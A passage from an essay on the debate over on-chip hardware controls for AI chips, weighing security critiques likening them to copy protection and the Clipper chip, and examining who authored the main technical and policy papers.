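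Rohlf (2024) made this comparison on his personal website on 7 April, three months after the CNAS and RAND reports. According to CSET's *Chris Rohlf* page, he has worked in cybersecurity since 2003, including on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a security engineer at Meta. He is also a non-resident fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, so he works in both professions.

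Rohlf considers the mechanisms very similar to digital rights management in design, implementation and enforcement. He uses the comparison mainly to predict how they might fail, and does not accuse anyone of building a government back door. He expects a state would obtain the firmware and search it for flaws, and might try to steal the source code or compromise the engineers who wrote it. Software inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) is often written in C, a language in which certain memory errors are easy to make. Moving the mechanism into hardware would make it harder to defeat, but it would also cost more per chip, be harder to update and use space that could hold more computing cores.

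Security flaws in these mechanisms are also hard to repair. Ordinary software customers usually want a security fix, but the owners of these chips may prefer to keep the flaw. Rohlf concludes that the implementation must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. That is too strong for a minimally adversarial context, but much more convincing when the owner is a state evading export controls, which is the case he has in mind.

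The following month, *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* drew a different argument from copy protection. It objects that digital rights management has locked customers in to particular companies, and warns that on-chip controls could restrict ordinary commercial activity, especially under a government that favours certain firms. This objection is about power, so better engineering wouldn't answer it, and a perfectly secure chip would make the problem worse.

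The two sides can easily draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Someone who dislikes copy protection could cite both of Longview's precedents, the iPhone and the mining limits, as examples of manufacturers deciding what people may do with their own property.

Policy researchers reasonably reply that a narrow check inside the hardware is an alternative to having officials look through a company's records. That December, CNAS (2024) argued that without such checks, keeping AI out of the hands of malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime that would harm competitiveness and democratic values. Whether this is reassuring depends largely on whether one expects the surveillance to happen anyway.

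The Clipper chip is the strongest historical reason for doubt. The US government defended the chip's back door as a way to stop terrorists, and agencies would have had to establish their authority before listening to a call. The chip still failed, and O'Gara and colleagues expect people to be sceptical of anything that sounds similar.

Clipper and hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) differ in scope. Clipper would have exposed private conversations, while most HEMs apply to data-centre chips that hardly any individual could afford. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming chips and consider limiting monitoring to catastrophic or national-security risks, where punishing a developer afterwards would be inadequate. But they acknowledge that people may eventually be able to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware, and a government might then want to extend the rules to it. They recommend reviewing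 the rules at least once a year, which offers critics only limited reassurance because a review could widen the rules as well as narrow them.

Their other safeguards include clear legal limits on who may see what, protection for whistleblowers, public consultation and court review. These address the worry about abuse more directly than any circuit could, but a later government could repeal them, which is a good reason to also require several countries to approve an update. Nvidia's concern about foreign customers is relevant because those customers have no vote in the United States and little reason to rely on its courts.

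No design can fully remove both the objection that the chip resembles Clipper and the objection that it resembles copy protection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could enforce agreed rules locally and send no information to a regulator. That would make it much less like Clipper, but it would block some things its owner wants to do, as copy protection does. A chip that only reports what it has done leaves the owner free to use it, but someone has to receive the reports, which brings back the Clipper objection.

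Another suggestion is that the owner should know about and agree to every disclosure. This works well for a developer who wants to prove something, because the developer can decide whether the proof is worth the loss of privacy. It works less well for catching a cheat, who can refuse. The regulator would then have to decide what a refusal means, and if the penalty for refusing is losing access to chips, the owner's consent isn't entirely free.

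Publishing the design would let owners check for hidden reporting channels. Manufacturers might object that this would also help competitors and attackers, so O'Gara and colleagues propose publishing only how the mechanism works. This compromise is sensible for a separate guarantee processor but harder to apply to security features spread throughout the chip.

Rohlf's objections and those in the op-ed are public, but the replies are less direct. Neither CNAS in December 2024 nor the workshop report answers Rohlf by name, and the two groups don't seem to have debated the subject publicly. Separating the different purposes probably helped most. Letting a company prove where its own chips are is very different from letting a government switch off someone else's, even though both rely on a key inside the chip. Labels can blur this distinction. Longterm Wiki's summary of the RAND paper lists "kill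 switches" among the paper's mechanisms, a term that could mean either a temporary slowdown after a licence expires or permanent destruction.

### Who wrote the main papers?

Ansari attributes all these misunderstandings to the governance literature on hardware, which he claims is "almost entirely written by policy researchers, legal scholars, and political scientists" who don't examine the technology in detail. His claim does not fit the papers that designed or closely examined the main mechanisms.

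Kulp, Aarne and Petrie, who were lead authors on the RAND paper, the CNAS report and the licensing designs, all have technical backgrounds. Most of the people who wrote the workshop report were hardware academics. A week after Ansari's paper came out, Ilhan and colleagues published a threat model for chip manufacturing.

Ansari's own paper contains some of the best evidence against his argument. He gets his transistor counts from Petrie, his account of the H100's security features largely from Kulp's team, and much of his discussion of enclosures from the FlexHEG designers. He does not discuss the workshop report, which is the most obvious counterexample. Rohlf, a critic with two decades of security experience, strongly recommended both the RAND and CNAS reports and said they covered more technical ground and more of the threat model than his own essay.

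The claim is fairer if it covers everything written that mentions these mechanisms. Ansari also surveyed proposals for treaties, international agencies and compute thresholds. Many of these take the hardware for granted, which is how *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* came to misdescribe Petrie's meter. The designs come from a small number of technical papers, which are cited in a much larger body of policy writing, sometimes carefully and sometimes not.

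A computer science degree also isn't the same as experience in chip security. A machine learning expert may know little about side channels, and someone who specialises in them may never have worked in a data centre. Petrie's guesswork about the H100 suggests a more accurate version of Ansari's complaint, which is that few people who publish on these mechanisms have had access to the internal design of the chips they want to change.

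Participants have said more about changing their own minds than about their disagreements with one another. Petrie acknowledged the weaknesses of his firmware lock the year after he proposed it, and the FlexHEG designers explained why they had scaled back their original vision. Both accounts are useful to anyone starting similar work, but neither identifies who raised the decisive objection or how the others reacted.

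The workshop report is even less personal. In the acknowledgements, O'Gara and colleagues confirm that the Center for AI Safety organised the meeting. They also thank participants who contributed to the discussion but could not help write the report, including Patrick Schaumont, Sanjit Seshia, Simha Sethumadhavan and Caleb Withers, but don't say what any of them thought. Later engineers would have learned more about the discussion from a short list of the points the group failed to agree on than from another statement of consensus.
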